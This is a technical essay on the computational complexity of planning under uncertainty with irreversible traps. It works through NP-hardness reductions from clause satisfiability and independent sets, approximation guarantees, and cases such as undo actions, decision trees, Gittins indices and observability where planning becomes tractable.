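A planner that chooses one action at a time is subject to the same limit. Running it on a simulated agent that never wins, and recording the value it chooses for each variable, produces an assignment as good as its policy. If the planner randomises, repeated runs will probably find an assignment nearly as good as its average one. A fast randomised planner with a ratio above 7/8 would therefore give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most researchers also think impossible.

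Håstad proves a lower limit, 1/2, for systems of linear equations modulo 2 with three variables in each equation. This limit doesn't carry over directly to planning with visible states, because whether an equation holds depends on all three values. The visible state would have to include a running total, and the agent could tell from any change in the total that the variable it had just set was in the hidden equation. Clauses avoid this problem because one true part makes a clause true, so the environment does not have to store earlier choices.

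Posterior sampling may do much worse than flipping coins. Suppose the clauses share no variables and contain no negations, so that setting every variable to true wins under every hypothesis. A posterior-sampling agent draws one clause and makes it true, but the variables in the other clauses don't affect whether it wins under the hypothesis it drew. If it sets those variables to false by default, it wins only when it has drawn the hidden clause, which happens with probability $1/m$.

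### Several clauses in a row

Choosing by coin flip works less well when the agent must win several rounds. In this version, the environment draws $k$ clauses at the start, independently and uniformly, and the agent plays the clause problem against each clause in turn. A loss in any round is permanent, and the agent earns reward only after winning every round. The visible state gives the round and the variable, so there are $kn+2$ states. Each hypothesis is a sequence of $k$ clauses, so there are $m^k$ hypotheses.

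Nothing the agent sees in one round tells it anything about the next clause. If the best assignment satisfies a fraction $v$ of the clauses, then no policy can win any round with probability above $v$, whatever happened before, and repeating the best assignment achieves $v$ each time. The Bayes-optimal value is therefore $v^k$, apart from discounting. For a satisfiable formula it is 1, and for a formula from the other side of Håstad's gap it is at most

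$$\Big(\frac78+\varepsilon\Big)^k .$$

For any fixed $\delta>0$, some fixed number of rounds brings this below $\delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, 18 rounds are enough for $\delta=0.1$ and 35 for $\delta=0.01$. Since $k$ does not grow with the formula, a list of $m^k$ hypotheses has polynomial length.

Suppose a fast planner always found a policy with value above $\delta$ whenever some policy was certain to succeed. We could then test whether a formula is satisfiable by running the planner on the chained problem and simulating its policy under every hypothesis. The policy would have value above $\delta$ if the formula were satisfiable, but no policy could if the formula were on the other side of the gap. So it is NP-hard to find a policy that survives with probability 0.01, even given a promise that some policy survives for certain. It also follows that no fast planner can guarantee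 any fixed additive error below 1. This leaves almost no guarantee, since even an agent that earns nothing has an error of at most 1 when values are normalised.

Planning remains hard even when the agent has a safe way out. Suppose that at the start it may decline to play and receive 0.5 on every step instead. With 18 rounds, the best value is either 1, by playing, or 0.5, by declining. A planner that always declines gets 0.5, and no fast planner can guarantee noticeably more, because it would have to recognise which formulas are safe to play. Declining therefore limits a fast planner's loss, but the planner may still get only half of the best value.

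The same construction makes it hard to decide whether low regret is possible. An agent that knows the hidden clauses wins every round, so the Bayesian regret of the best policy tends to $1-v^k$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This limit is zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Every hypothesis has traps whether or not the formula is satisfiable, and it is NP-hard to tell whether some policy avoids them all or every policy has regret close to 1.

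The nearest published counterpart is the chain of $m^2$ rounds that Lusena and colleagues use for agents without observations. Their environment draws a fresh clause for each round. Drawing all the clauses at the start would not change the agent's prospects, but it would change the length of the input. A POMDP with fresh draws needs only polynomially many hidden states, while a list of every clause sequence as a fixed hypothesis would need $m^{m^2}$ entries, or $10^{100}$ for 10 clauses and 100 rounds. Lusena and colleagues need so many rounds because they start from formulas where the best assignment may fail only one clause. Håstad's theorem provides a wider gap at the start, so a fixed number of rounds is enough and an explicit prior can list all the sequences.

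A list of polynomial length can still be very long. The table gives the largest formula that fits into a list of a million hypotheses and the value that separates the hard cases from a value of 1, ignoring $\varepsilon$.

| Rounds | Value to distinguish from 1 | Clauses in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.766 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.670 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.449 | 10 |
| 18 | 0.090 | 2 |

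A formula with two clauses is trivial to solve. For lists that a computer could store, the chain therefore gives a credible obstacle only to modest accuracy, and the extreme gaps matter for which general guarantees are possible. If the input can instead describe the prior as $k$ independent draws, without listing every combination, its size grows with $k$ times $m$, so 100 rounds with 100 clauses are easy to write down. Formulas on the low side of the gap would then have a value of about two in a million.

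### One hypothesis for each vertex

The chain uses most of its hypotheses for repetition. Another planning problem, based on a graph, gives a limit that falls almost as fast as the number of hypotheses grows, although the Bayes-optimal value in that problem is below 1.

A graph consists of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges. Two joined vertices are neighbours. In the graph problem, each of the $m$ vertices is one hypothesis, with probability $1/m$. The vertices come up in a fixed order, and the agent chooses or skips each one. If the true hypothesis is $v$, the agent must choose $v$ and none of its neighbours. As soon as it breaks this rule, it enters a state that it can never leave and where it gets no reward. If it gets past the last vertex, it gets a reward of 1 on every step from then on. The problem has $m+2$ states and two actions, and every hypothesis is deterministic.

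As in the clause problem, the agent learns only that it has not yet lost, so a deterministic policy amounts to a set $C$ of chosen vertices. The agent survives under exactly those hypotheses $v$ that belong to $C$ and have no neighbour in $C$. No two of these surviving vertices can be neighbours, so they form what graph theorists call an independent set. Conversely, if the agent chooses an independent set, it survives under every member. Writing $\alpha(G)$ for the size of the largest independent set in the graph $G$, we get

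$$V^*=\frac{\alpha(G)}{m}.$$

Every successful run takes the same number of steps, so discounting multiplies all policies' values by the same factor and leaves their ratios alone.

Consider a graph with five vertices, where vertex 1 is joined to 2, 3 and 4, and vertex 4 is also joined to 5.

| Vertices the agent chooses | Hypotheses under which it survives | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 2/5 |
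| 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 3/5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 2/5 |
| All five | None | 0 |

The best value is 3/5. An agent following the policy in the third row leaves out vertex 1 and loses if 1 is the hidden vertex. If it survives, it assigns probability 1/4 to each of the other four vertices. It can then choose 2 and 3 safely, because those choices lose only if 1 is the hidden vertex, which has been ruled out. Leaving out 4 loses with probability 1/4, the chance that 4 is the hidden vertex, and choosing 5 is then safe. The chance of surviving is $\tfrac45\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac35$. An agent that greedily chooses every vertex with no chosen neighbour takes 1 first, has to leave out 2, 3 and 4, and survives with probability 2/5.

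An informed agent would survive every time, so the two-fifths of value missing from the best policy is the price of not knowing the hidden vertex. What makes the problem hard is the size of the further losses in large graphs. Zuckerman (2007), in *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number*, proves that for every $\varepsilon>0$ it is NP-hard to approximate the largest clique in a graph with $m$ vertices to within a factor of $m^{1-\varepsilon}$. A clique is a set of vertices that are all neighbours of one another. Replacing edges by gaps and gaps by edges turns cliques into independent sets, so the theorem covers those too. Because anyone can read an independent set off a policy, it follows that no polynomial-time planner can guarantee an approximation ratio of

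$$\frac{1}{m^{1-\varepsilon}}$$

unless P equals NP. For a million hypotheses and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expression is about 0.000004. (The theorem concerns large graphs in general and makes no promise about any particular size.)

The Bayes-optimal value in such cases need not be tiny. A planner can always choose a single vertex and survive with probability $1/m$, so its ratio is at least $1/\alpha(G)$. For the ratio to be as bad as $1/m^{1-\varepsilon}$, the graph must have an independent set of at least $m^{1-\varepsilon}$ vertices. The Bayes-optimal value is then at least $m^{-\varepsilon}$. This is about 0.25 in the example with a million hypotheses, so the best policy could survive about a quarter of the time while a fast planner survives a few times in a million.

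The hard graphs also come from spot-checked proofs. Each vertex pairs one set of the verifier's coin flips with one set of answers the verifier would accept, and an edge joins two vertices whose answers contradict each other. The vertices consistent with a single written proof form an independent set, which is large only if the verifier accepts that proof for many sets of coin flips. Vertices with the same coin flips but different answers are always neighbours, so the agent can survive under at most one of them. The best value therefore stays below 1 even when a perfect proof exists, whereas it can equal 1 in the chained clause problem.

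Repeating the checks widens the gap, but using every combination of checks would multiply the number of vertices, much as the chain needs $m^k$ hypotheses. Zuckerman instead uses a disperser, which selects a modest number of groups of checks so that a bad proof passes every check in only a few groups. Håstad had earlier selected the groups at random, which gives the exponent $1-\varepsilon$ only under the stronger assumption that some problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithm that always answers correctly. Assuming only that P and NP differ, Håstad's result gave an exponent of $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, which would have ruled out planners with a ratio of about $1/\sqrt m$ but not worse ones.

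### What a fast planner can always secure

A simple rule comes close to this limit. It applies to every explicit prior, with deterministic or random transitions, as long as no reward is negative:

1. For each hypothesis $i$, compute the best policy $\pi_i$ and its value $V_i$ by dynamic programming, as if the hypothesis were known to be true.
2. Multiply each value by the probability of its hypothesis, and pick the hypothesis with the largest product $w_iV_i$.
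3. Follow $\pi_i$ for the whole run.

If $i$ is the true hypothesis, the agent earns $V_i$ on average, and if it is false, the agent earns at least nothing. The value of the rule is therefore at least $w_iV_i$. The largest of $m$ non-negative numbers is at least their average, and no policy can earn more than $V_j$ under hypothesis $j$, so

$$V^{\pi_i}\;\ge\;\max_j w_jV_j\;\ge\;\frac1m\sum_{j}w_jV_j\;\ge\;\frac{V^*}{m}.$$

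The rule earns at least $1/m$ of the Bayes-optimal value, and even $1/m$ of what the informed agent expects, since the sum represents that expectation. Together with Zuckerman's theorem, this nearly settles the worst case for non-negative rewards. A fast planner can always achieve a ratio of $1/m$, but none can guarantee $1/m^{1-\varepsilon}$. Kosoy has asked for approximation algorithms whose guarantee is close to the limit for all fast algorithms, and judged by that standard alone, this crude rule qualifies.

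The gap between the two bounds is small. Zuckerman also proves, under a stronger assumption, that approximating the largest clique to within $m/2^{(\log m)^{1-c}}$ is hard for some constant $c>0$. In the graph problem, a fast planner with the corresponding ratio of $2^{(\log m)^{1-c}}/m$ would give every problem in NP a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, that is, one that runs in time $2^{(\log n)^{d}}$ on inputs of size $n$ for some constant $d$. Zuckerman notes that the best known algorithms for cliques improve on the trivial ratio only by a power of $\log m$.

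In any planning problem with deterministic hypotheses, a planner can beat $1/m$ by a logarithmic factor. It divides the hypotheses into blocks of size $K$, solves each block exactly, counting only the reward earned under that block's hypotheses, and follows the policy for the best block. A block has at most $2^K-1$ beliefs, so this takes polynomial time if $K$ is about $\log_2 m$. Let $W_B$ be the best total for block $B$, with each hypothesis weighted by its original probability. The Bayes-optimal policy earns at most $W_B$ from each block, so $V^*$ is at most the sum of the $W_B$. The policy for the best block therefore earns at least $V^*$ divided by the number of blocks. With a million hypotheses in blocks of 20, the guaranteed ratio rises from one in a million to one in 50,000. Each block has about a million beliefs, so the computation is slow but still polynomial.

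The rule with one hypothesis can perform as badly as its guarantee allows, even on an easy problem. Suppose there are $m$ buttons, one of which leads to Heaven and the rest to Hell, and a quick test reveals the good one. The Bayes-optimal policy takes the test and has a value close to 1. An agent following the rule assumes that a particular button is the good one and presses it without testing, for a value of $1/m$. The agent could choose a new policy whenever the evidence rules out its hypothesis without losing the guarantee, which counts only runs in which that hypothesis is true. This would not help with the buttons, because the agent is already in Hell when the evidence arrives.

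The restriction to non-negative rewards is essential. In the tiger problem, the rule opens a door without listening, which has a negative expected reward, while the Bayes-optimal policy listens first and has a positive expected reward. When rewards can be negative, a policy that suits one hypothesis may lose an unlimited amount under the others, and the proof fails because it requires each false hypothesis to contribute at least zero.

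The worst cases arise only when many hypotheses have similar weight. If a single product $w_iV_i$ makes up half of the total, the rule earns at least half of the Bayes-optimal value, however many hypotheses there are. A planner can also drop unlikely hypotheses, as Bordais and Raskin do for long-run conditions. For any reward between 0 and 1, it loses at most the total probability of the hypotheses it drops. If 20 deterministic hypotheses hold 99% of the probability, a planner can drop the rest, solve the remaining problem, which has about a million beliefs, and lose at most 0.01. Under the uniform priors of the clause and graph problems, it would have to keep 99% of the hypotheses for the same guarantee.

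Brunskill states in *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* that a planner can efficiently compute the Bayes-optimal policy for many problems with a finite list of possible worlds. In Brunskill's experiments, that policy can do substantially better than a leading learning algorithm whose guarantee limits the number of bad steps. These results are compatible with the limits above because those limits depend on formulas and graphs built to hide their solutions, which a practical list of possible worlds may not contain.

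## Is irreversibility what makes the problem hard?

In the clause and graph problems, a single wrong choice can permanently end the agent's chances, and no fast planner can guarantee a good share of the best value. This suggests that irreversibility causes the difficulty, but the two problems also share other features: the agent's choices all bear on one hidden fact, they come in a fixed order, and the agent gets only one run. We can change these features one at a time and see whether planning stays hard.

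### Letting the agent undo its mistakes

Suppose an agent in the "lose" state of the clause problem can return to the first variable, and the hidden clause stays the same. The agent can choose any assignment on the first run. If it loses, that assignment made every part of the hidden clause false, so the opposite assignment makes every part true. The agent therefore wins within $2n+1$ steps without examining the formula. With a lifetime of $100n$ steps, its value is at least 0.98.

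Undo also removes the extreme gaps in the chained version. If an agent that loses a round can return to the start of that round, it wins all 18 rounds in at most $18(2n+1)$ steps. Without undo, it is NP-hard to find a policy that wins all 18 with probability 0.1, even when some policy is certain to win them all.

In the graph problem, an agent that could undo its mistakes could succeed within $m$ runs by choosing a different single vertex on each run. A quicker method is to skip every vertex on the first run until it loses. It loses when it skips the hidden vertex, so it learns which vertex to choose on the second run, and it chooses only that one.

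Exact planning is still NP-hard. Suppose an agent that has made its clause true must wait until the end of the run to collect its reward. If the best assignment satisfies a fraction $v$ of the clauses, the Bayes-optimal value is

$$\gamma^n\big(v+(1-v)\gamma^{n+1}\big),$$

so anyone who could compute this value exactly could work out $v$. But the value now depends only weakly on $v$. Between a satisfiable formula and one with $v$ close to 7/8, it differs by about 0.03 when the lifetime is $n$ steps, 0.01 when it is $10n$, and 0.001 when it is $100n$. A planner that can tolerate an error of 0.01 can ignore the difference once the lifetime is long enough.

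*Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a more general version of this argument for two hypotheses. It considers parts of a model where the agent can stay forever and keep returning to every state, whichever hypothesis is true. If some action there has different transition probabilities under the two hypotheses, the agent can repeat it until the observed frequencies show, almost certainly, which hypothesis holds. In contrast, Chatterjee and colleagues report that approximating the best worst-case value is NP-hard with only two hypotheses, even when the agent can never visit a state twice. (The permitted error is part of the input in that result.)

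### Too little time for a second run

An undo action helps only if the agent has time to use it. Suppose the clause problem keeps its undo action but ends after $n$ steps, with a reward of 1 if the agent has made the hidden clause true. The agent has time for only one run, so its best value is again $v$, and the 7/8 limit on fast planners applies again.

The chained version also becomes hard again under a deadline. Suppose each of the $k$ rounds lasts exactly $n$ steps and the deadline is $kn$. The agent can still return to an earlier state, but repeating a round uses up time it can't recover and makes it finish late. It therefore has to win every round at the first attempt, and its best value is $v^k$.

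Optimal decision trees are the best-studied example of planning in which the only loss is wasted effort. An agent has to identify the true hypothesis out of $m$ by running tests. Each test takes some effort and divides the hypotheses into groups by answer. Tests don't change the environment, so a bad choice wastes only the effort of running the test. A decision tree specifies which test to run after each series of answers. With eight hypotheses and yes-or-no tests, three tests are enough if each can split the remaining hypotheses in half. If each test can only check whether one particular hypothesis is true, the agent may need seven.

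Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the cheapest tree is NP-hard, but greedy methods come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest cost. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, gives one with an unusually simple proof:

1. Find a cheap set of tests that together split the remaining hypotheses into groups, each no larger than a fixed fraction of the current number.
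2. Run these tests one at a time until the number of remaining hypotheses has fallen to that fraction.
3. Repeat with the remaining hypotheses until only one is left.

This works because the optimal tree contains a path whose tests split the hypotheses as step 1 requires. The path starts at the root and follows the branch with the most hypotheses until no branch contains more than half of them. Its tests together cost no more than the whole tree does in the worst case, and an approximation algorithm for covering problems finds a set of tests that costs at most a constant factor more. Each repetition reduces the number of hypotheses by a fixed factor, so the number of repetitions is logarithmic. For $m$ hypotheses, Szyfelbein's algorithm costs less than $3.65\log_2 m$ times the optimum in the worst case and $7.3\log_2 m$ times on average, or about 36 and 73 times for 1,000 hypotheses.

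Apart from the constant, no fast algorithm can do better in general unless P equals NP. Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, explain that the proof starts from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few sets as possible. It makes each element a hypothesis and adds one special hypothesis that holds nearly all the probability. Each test checks whether the true hypothesis is in a particular set. To confirm the special hypothesis, the agent has to rule out every element, so its tests must cover them all. The average number of tests is therefore close to the size of the cover.

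This argument needs an uneven prior. When all hypotheses are equally likely, Li and colleagues report NP-hardness only for ratios below 4. They also give an algorithm that achieves a constant ratio in more than polynomial but less than exponential time. The exponential time hypothesis implies that satisfiability cannot be solved that fast, so if the hypothesis holds, achieving a ratio that grows with $m$ cannot be NP-hard. The clause problem has a uniform prior, so its hardness does not depend on uneven probabilities.

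Restrictions on the order of tests can make the problem much harder. Szyfelbein reports that when some tests must come before others, the best known general guarantee is an approximation factor of roughly the square root of the number of tests. Under a conjecture about finding dense parts of random graphs, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below about the twelfth root of that number.

All these ratios compare costs, which matter little over a long lifetime. Suppose each test takes one step and the agent earns 1 per step after identifying the true hypothesis. Every useful test rules out at least one of the $m$ hypotheses, so the agent needs at most $m-1$ tests. With 1,000 hypotheses and a lifetime of 100,000 steps, even a poor order of useful tests loses less than 0.01 of normalised value.

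### A new secret after every run

In the next version, the agent has unlimited time and can return to every state, but the secret changes. After each run of the clause problem, the agent spends $99n$ steps collecting its reward, which is 1 per step if it won and 0 if it lost. The environment then draws a new clause and the next run begins. (This makes it a POMDP but not a Bayes-adaptive MDP.)

Learning about the old clause doesn't help the agent with the new one, so it can do no better than use the best assignment on every run. Its long-run average reward is $0.99v$, which is as hard to approximate as $v$. Over 1,000 runs with the same clause, an agent that tries an assignment and then its opposite fails at most once. If the clause changes after every run, an agent that flips coins fails about 125 times, even if some assignment satisfies the whole formula and would never fail.

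The same method turns any hard problem with a deadline into one where the agent can keep returning to every state it could reach before. When the deadline passes, the environment redraws all its hidden facts and starts over. In the game Lusena and colleagues use to prove PSPACE-hardness, for example, the penalty box can release the agent after the last round. Approximating the average reward per cycle to within any fixed ratio is then PSPACE-hard, even though no punishment lasts beyond the end of a cycle.

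Repeated games show a similar contrast. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) studies a player whose opponent is a finite automaton with $n$ states. The player sees the opponent's moves but not its state. In one game, "contract", both sides choose 0 or 1, and the player earns 1 only when both choose 1, so the player has to steer the automaton towards states in which it often chooses 1.

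Suppose first that the automaton chooses its moves by flipping a biased coin in each state, but that its transitions are deterministic. Freund and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that learns to play nearly optimally, provided the cover time is polynomial. The cover time is the number of random moves needed to have at least an even chance of visiting every state. The player repeats a fixed series of moves until the automaton falls into a cycle, then measures how often the automaton chooses 1 in each state of the cycle over many visits. Without the condition on cover time, the automaton can be a combination lock, with a profitable state that only one series of $n-1$ moves can reach. As with the password, the player may then need exponentially many attempts.

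If transitions are random, the same series of moves can lead to different states. Freund and colleagues prove that approximating the best payoff over polynomially many rounds to within order $1/\sqrt n$ is PSPACE-complete in this case, even if the player has a full description of the automaton. The theorem does not limit cover time, so the hard automata may contain traps. The redrawn clause problem has no traps, and an agent that chooses its moves by coin flips visits all the hidden states within a polynomial number of runs. Planning for it is still NP-hard, so low cover time is not enough to make planning easy when transitions are random.

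*Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* studies environments in which the agent observes nothing and none of its actions has a lasting effect. For every $\varepsilon$, there is a number $n_0$ such that after any $n_0$ actions, the starting state affects the probabilities of the current states by at most $\varepsilon$. The last $n_0$ actions therefore determine the agent's belief almost exactly, so a finite MDP can approximate the planning problem. This lets an algorithm approximate the best long-run average reward to any accuracy, which is impossible for unobservable MDPs in general. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether the best average exceeds a given threshold, so this kind of undecidability does not require irreversible actions.

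The paper deliberately does not address running time. If the finite MDP has one state for each possible series of recent actions, two actions and $n_0=100$ already give about $10^{30}$ states. The redrawn clause problem also keeps no information about the old clause after each run, although it does not quite fit the definition, because two copies that start at different points in a run never synchronize. Its hardness suggests that losing information about the past is not enough to make planning fast.

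### Unknowns that are independent

Planning can be easy even with traps if the unknowns are independent. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses one of several "arms" at each step. The chosen arm gives a reward and moves to a new state, while the others don't change. Ten arms with ten states each have ten billion joint states, but the agent doesn't need to plan over them. It can calculate a number called the Gittins index for each arm separately and always choose the arm with the highest index.

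An arm's index is the guaranteed reward at which the agent would be indifferent between continuing with that arm and stopping to take the reward. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, illustrate it with Pandora's box, a search problem that Weitzman introduced in 1979. The agent pays to open boxes and can finally take the contents of one open box. It already has an open box worth 10. Opening either of two others costs 1. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1, for an expected gain of 1 instead of 0.6. To find the indices, we solve

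$$\tfrac12(14-g_1)=1,\qquad \tfrac15(18-g_2)=1,$$

which gives $g_1=12$ and $g_2=13$. The agent should therefore open box 2 first and, if it is empty, open box 1. This plan is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order.

The index rule is optimal even if arms can break permanently. If the run never ends, pulling an arm that breaks is not a trap, because an agent that would have pulled the arm later would have broken it then, and one that would never have pulled it loses only one step. But Scully and Terenin also allow an arm to end the whole run, which can create traps.

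Suppose there are 20 machines, each sound or faulty with equal probability, independently of the others. Inspecting a machine costs 0.05 and shows whether it is sound. The agent can run a machine only after inspecting it, and running it ends the whole run. A sound machine succeeds with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.1, and success pays 1. Running a faulty machine while a sound one is available is a permanent mistake. The indices are 0.9 for a machine known to be sound, 0.1 for one known to be faulty, and 0.8 for one not yet inspected, because

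$$\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12 g-0.05=g$$

has the solution $g=0.8$. The agent should inspect machines until it finds a sound one and then run it. This takes three short calculations, although the machines have about 3.5 billion joint states. For a general finite arm, Scully and Terenin report that the best known algorithm finds the indices in less than cubic time.

The method works because the agent learns nothing about the other arms by pulling one. If the contents of the boxes are correlated, opening one box changes the indices of the rest, and the proof no longer applies. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues, 2021) studies this case for an explicit prior over $m$ possible sets of contents, where the agent minimises the total opening cost plus the number in the box it takes. The paper shows that this problem is as hard to approximate as the optimal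 decision tree problem with equally likely hypotheses, up to slowly growing factors. Opened boxes stay available, so the agent loses only opening costs, and the added difficulty comes from correlation alone.

The difficulty also depends on what counts as a good policy. Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, compare their algorithm with the best policy that fixes the order of the boxes and decides only when to stop. The algorithm's cost is at most 4 times that policy's cost, and no fast algorithm can guarantee a lower ratio unless P equals NP. No one yet knows whether any constant ratio is possible against policies that can change the order. If the agent instead maximises the value it takes minus the opening costs, Bansal and colleagues report that no bounded ratio is possible, because the value and the costs can both be large while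 the difference between them is very small.

These results assume that the agent knows the prior. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues showed in *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2019) that if the agent only has samples from the prior, no efficient algorithm comes within any sublinear factor of the best policy that can change the order in which it opens boxes. Bansal and colleagues explain that the number in the first box may encode the location of the best box, and the agent cannot learn this code from samples. Faster computation would not help, because the agent lacks the information it needs.

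Independence is not always enough either. Suppose the agent may run a machine without inspecting it. If only one uninspected machine is left and all the others are faulty, running it immediately is worth 0.5, while inspecting it first is worth 0.45. If several uninspected machines are left, inspecting first is better. The best action for one machine therefore depends on the state of the others, so a separate index for each machine is not enough. Scully and Terenin report that Pandora's box is NP-hard when the agent may take unopened boxes, although fast algorithms can get as close to the optimum as desired. Constraints on the order of opening can make even close approximation hard. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) proves that if a box may have several prerequisites, guaranteeing even 0.9997 of the optimal value is NP-hard.

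### A single choice

If the agent makes only one choice and the prior is explicit, planning is easy. The agent looks up the probability of its evidence under each of the $m$ hypotheses, applies Bayes' rule, and compares the expected rewards of its actions. We could treat the clause problem as a single choice of a whole assignment, but the input would then have to list $2^n$ actions. If the agent makes the choices one at a time, a short input can describe exponentially many plans.

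A single choice can still be hard if the agent has no table of probabilities. In Liu (2026), *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, the agent sees a signal and has a description of the process that produced it, in the form of a circuit that takes the true hypothesis and some random bits as input. To see why this is difficult, take the two-button problem with equal probabilities for X and Y, and let $\phi$ be a formula about the random bits. Under X, a lamp lights with probability 0.6 if the bits make $\phi$ true and 0.4 if they make it false. Under Y, these probabilities are the other way round. If a fraction $z$ of all possible bit strings make $\phi$ true, then

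$$\Pr(X\mid\text{lamp lit})=0.4+0.2z.$$

Button A is the better choice exactly when $z$ is above 1/2. Deciding whether $z$ is above 1/2 is at least as hard as satisfiability and probably much harder. Liu proves that, under a standard complexity assumption, a fast algorithm can always make the exact Bayes-optimal choice only if one action is best under every hypothesis.

In this example, a wrong choice loses little expected reward when $z$ is close to 1/2, but Liu also shows that good approximations are hard to compute. Suppose the right button gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0.1. An agent that ignores the signal and always presses A gets at least 10% of the best expected reward after any signal. Unless P equals NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 10% after every signal, even if only two signals are possible. Averaged over signals, always pressing A gives an expected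 reward of 0.55. Under a stronger assumption, on which some cryptography also relies, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 55% of the Bayes-optimal value. The proof of this second limit uses exponentially many possible signals. With polynomially many, the agent can simulate the process under each hypothesis, count how often each signal appears, and use those frequencies in place of the missing table. With high probability, the resulting policy is nearly optimal on average.

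If the agent could press the other button after a mistake, it would not need to interpret the signal at all.

### Does a second attempt make the difference?

These comparisons suggest that the difficulty depends on whether the agent gets a second attempt at the same unknown, not on whether it can return to an earlier state. Another version of the clause problem separates these two conditions by placing two copies of the problem in sequence, with the same hidden clause in both. An agent that loses in the first copy moves on to the second and can never go back, but it wins the second by using the opposite assignment. Planning is therefore easy even though no step can be undone.

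| Problem | Can the agent return to earlier states? | Second attempt at the same unknown? | Is near-optimal planning hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause problem with traps | No | No | Yes |
| With undo and a long lifetime | Yes | Yes | No |
| With undo and a deadline of $n$ steps | Yes | No time for one | Yes |
| With a new clause after every run | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two copies in a row, same clause | No | Yes | No |
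| Optimal decision tree | Yes | Yes, at a cost | Yes, if the cost must be within less than a logarithmic factor |
| Independent machines that end the run | No | No | No |
| Single choice with a table of probabilities | No | No | No |
| Single choice with signals from a circuit | No | No | Yes |

In all five versions of the clause problem, planning is hard exactly when the agent lacks a usable second attempt. The regret bounds for posterior sampling extend the easy cases to any explicit prior, as long as the agent can recover from its mistakes reasonably quickly under every hypothesis and lives long enough. The clause problem is unusual in needing only one extra attempt, because two opposite assignments cover every possibility. Finding a password may take a separate attempt for each hypothesis.

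The lack of a second attempt does not by itself make planning hard. The agent with 20 machines can run only one, but it can assess each machine separately. In the clause problem, every choice affects the chance of winning under many hypotheses, and the best value for one variable depends on the values of the others. With an explicit prior, the clause problem is hard because the agent must make many connected choices before it learns whether they were right, and cannot correct them afterward.

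## Which limits on what is hidden make planning with traps tractable?

In the clause and graph problems, the agent gets no second attempt and can have exponentially many beliefs. A planner can be fast despite traps if it needs only a short summary of the agent's belief. Such a summary is enough in some problems because observations are informative, and in others because there are few hypotheses. Neither condition restricts the transitions, so any action may do permanent damage.

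The bounds can be illustrated with an environment that has 10 states, 2 actions, 100 steps and a reward of at most 1 per step. The planner may lose 1 unit of reward out of a possible 100. If there are also 10 possible observations, there are about $20^{99}$, or $10^{129}$, histories, which is too many for a planner to consider.

### Observations that tell beliefs apart

Let $K$ be the sensor, a table that gives the probability of each observation in each state. An agent with belief $b$ expects its next observation to follow the distribution $Kb$. The sensor is observable with constant $\kappa>0$ if, for every two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

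$$\lVert Kb-Kb'\rVert_1\ \ge\ \kappa\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Golowich and colleagues call this condition γ-observability, but $\gamma$ already stands for the discount factor here. A sensor that shows the true state with probability 1/2 and a random state otherwise halves every difference between beliefs, so it has $\kappa=\tfrac12$. In the 1987 hardness proof nothing the agent sees depends on the hidden clause, so $\kappa=0$.

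Even when every two states look different, some beliefs about the state can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose there are four states and four symbols. State 1 shows A or B, state 2 shows C or D, state 3 shows A or C, and state 4 shows B or D, with equal probabilities. Any two states produce clearly different distributions of symbols. But an agent that believes it is in state 1 or 2, with equal probability, expects all four symbols equally often, and so does one that believes the same of states 3 and 4. The sensor cannot separate these two beliefs, so $\kappa=0$. Golowich and colleagues use larger patterns of this kind to hide the clauses of a formula, and show that distinguishing pairs of states does not make planning fast, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. The usual form of this hypothesis is that no algorithm can decide satisfiability in time $2^{o(n)}$ for formulas with $n$ variables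 and three variables per clause.

### Why the starting belief stops mattering

Suppose two agents see the same actions and observations, but one starts from the correct belief $b$ and the other from a wrong belief $b'$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,b')$, measures how far apart they are. When both agents apply the same transition, the divergence cannot grow. When they update on an observation it may grow, but on average it shrinks. If $b_+$ and $b'_+$ are the updated beliefs, then

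$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(b_+\,\|\,b'_+)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,b')-\mathrm{KL}(Kb\,\|\,Kb').$$

The last term measures how differently the two agents predicted the observation. Observability makes it at least $\tfrac12\kappa^2\lVert b-b'\rVert_1^2$, so the agents' beliefs move closer together whenever they differ.

This argument alone gives a slow rate. To bring the difference down to $\eta$, it needs a number of steps proportional to $1/(\kappa^2\eta)$, and planning over $H$ steps requires an $\eta$ of about $\varepsilon/H^2$. The number of steps would then exceed the whole run. Golowich and colleagues get a faster rate by also considering how much the divergence varies from one observation to another. If it varies a lot, its square root falls on average even when the divergence itself barely does. If it varies little, the beliefs must differ enough for the inequality above to give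 a large reduction. After $t$ steps, an agent that started from the uniform belief differs from the correct one by an expected amount of at most order

$$|S|\,(1-c\,\kappa^4)^t$$

for some constant $c>0$, whatever policy the agents follow.

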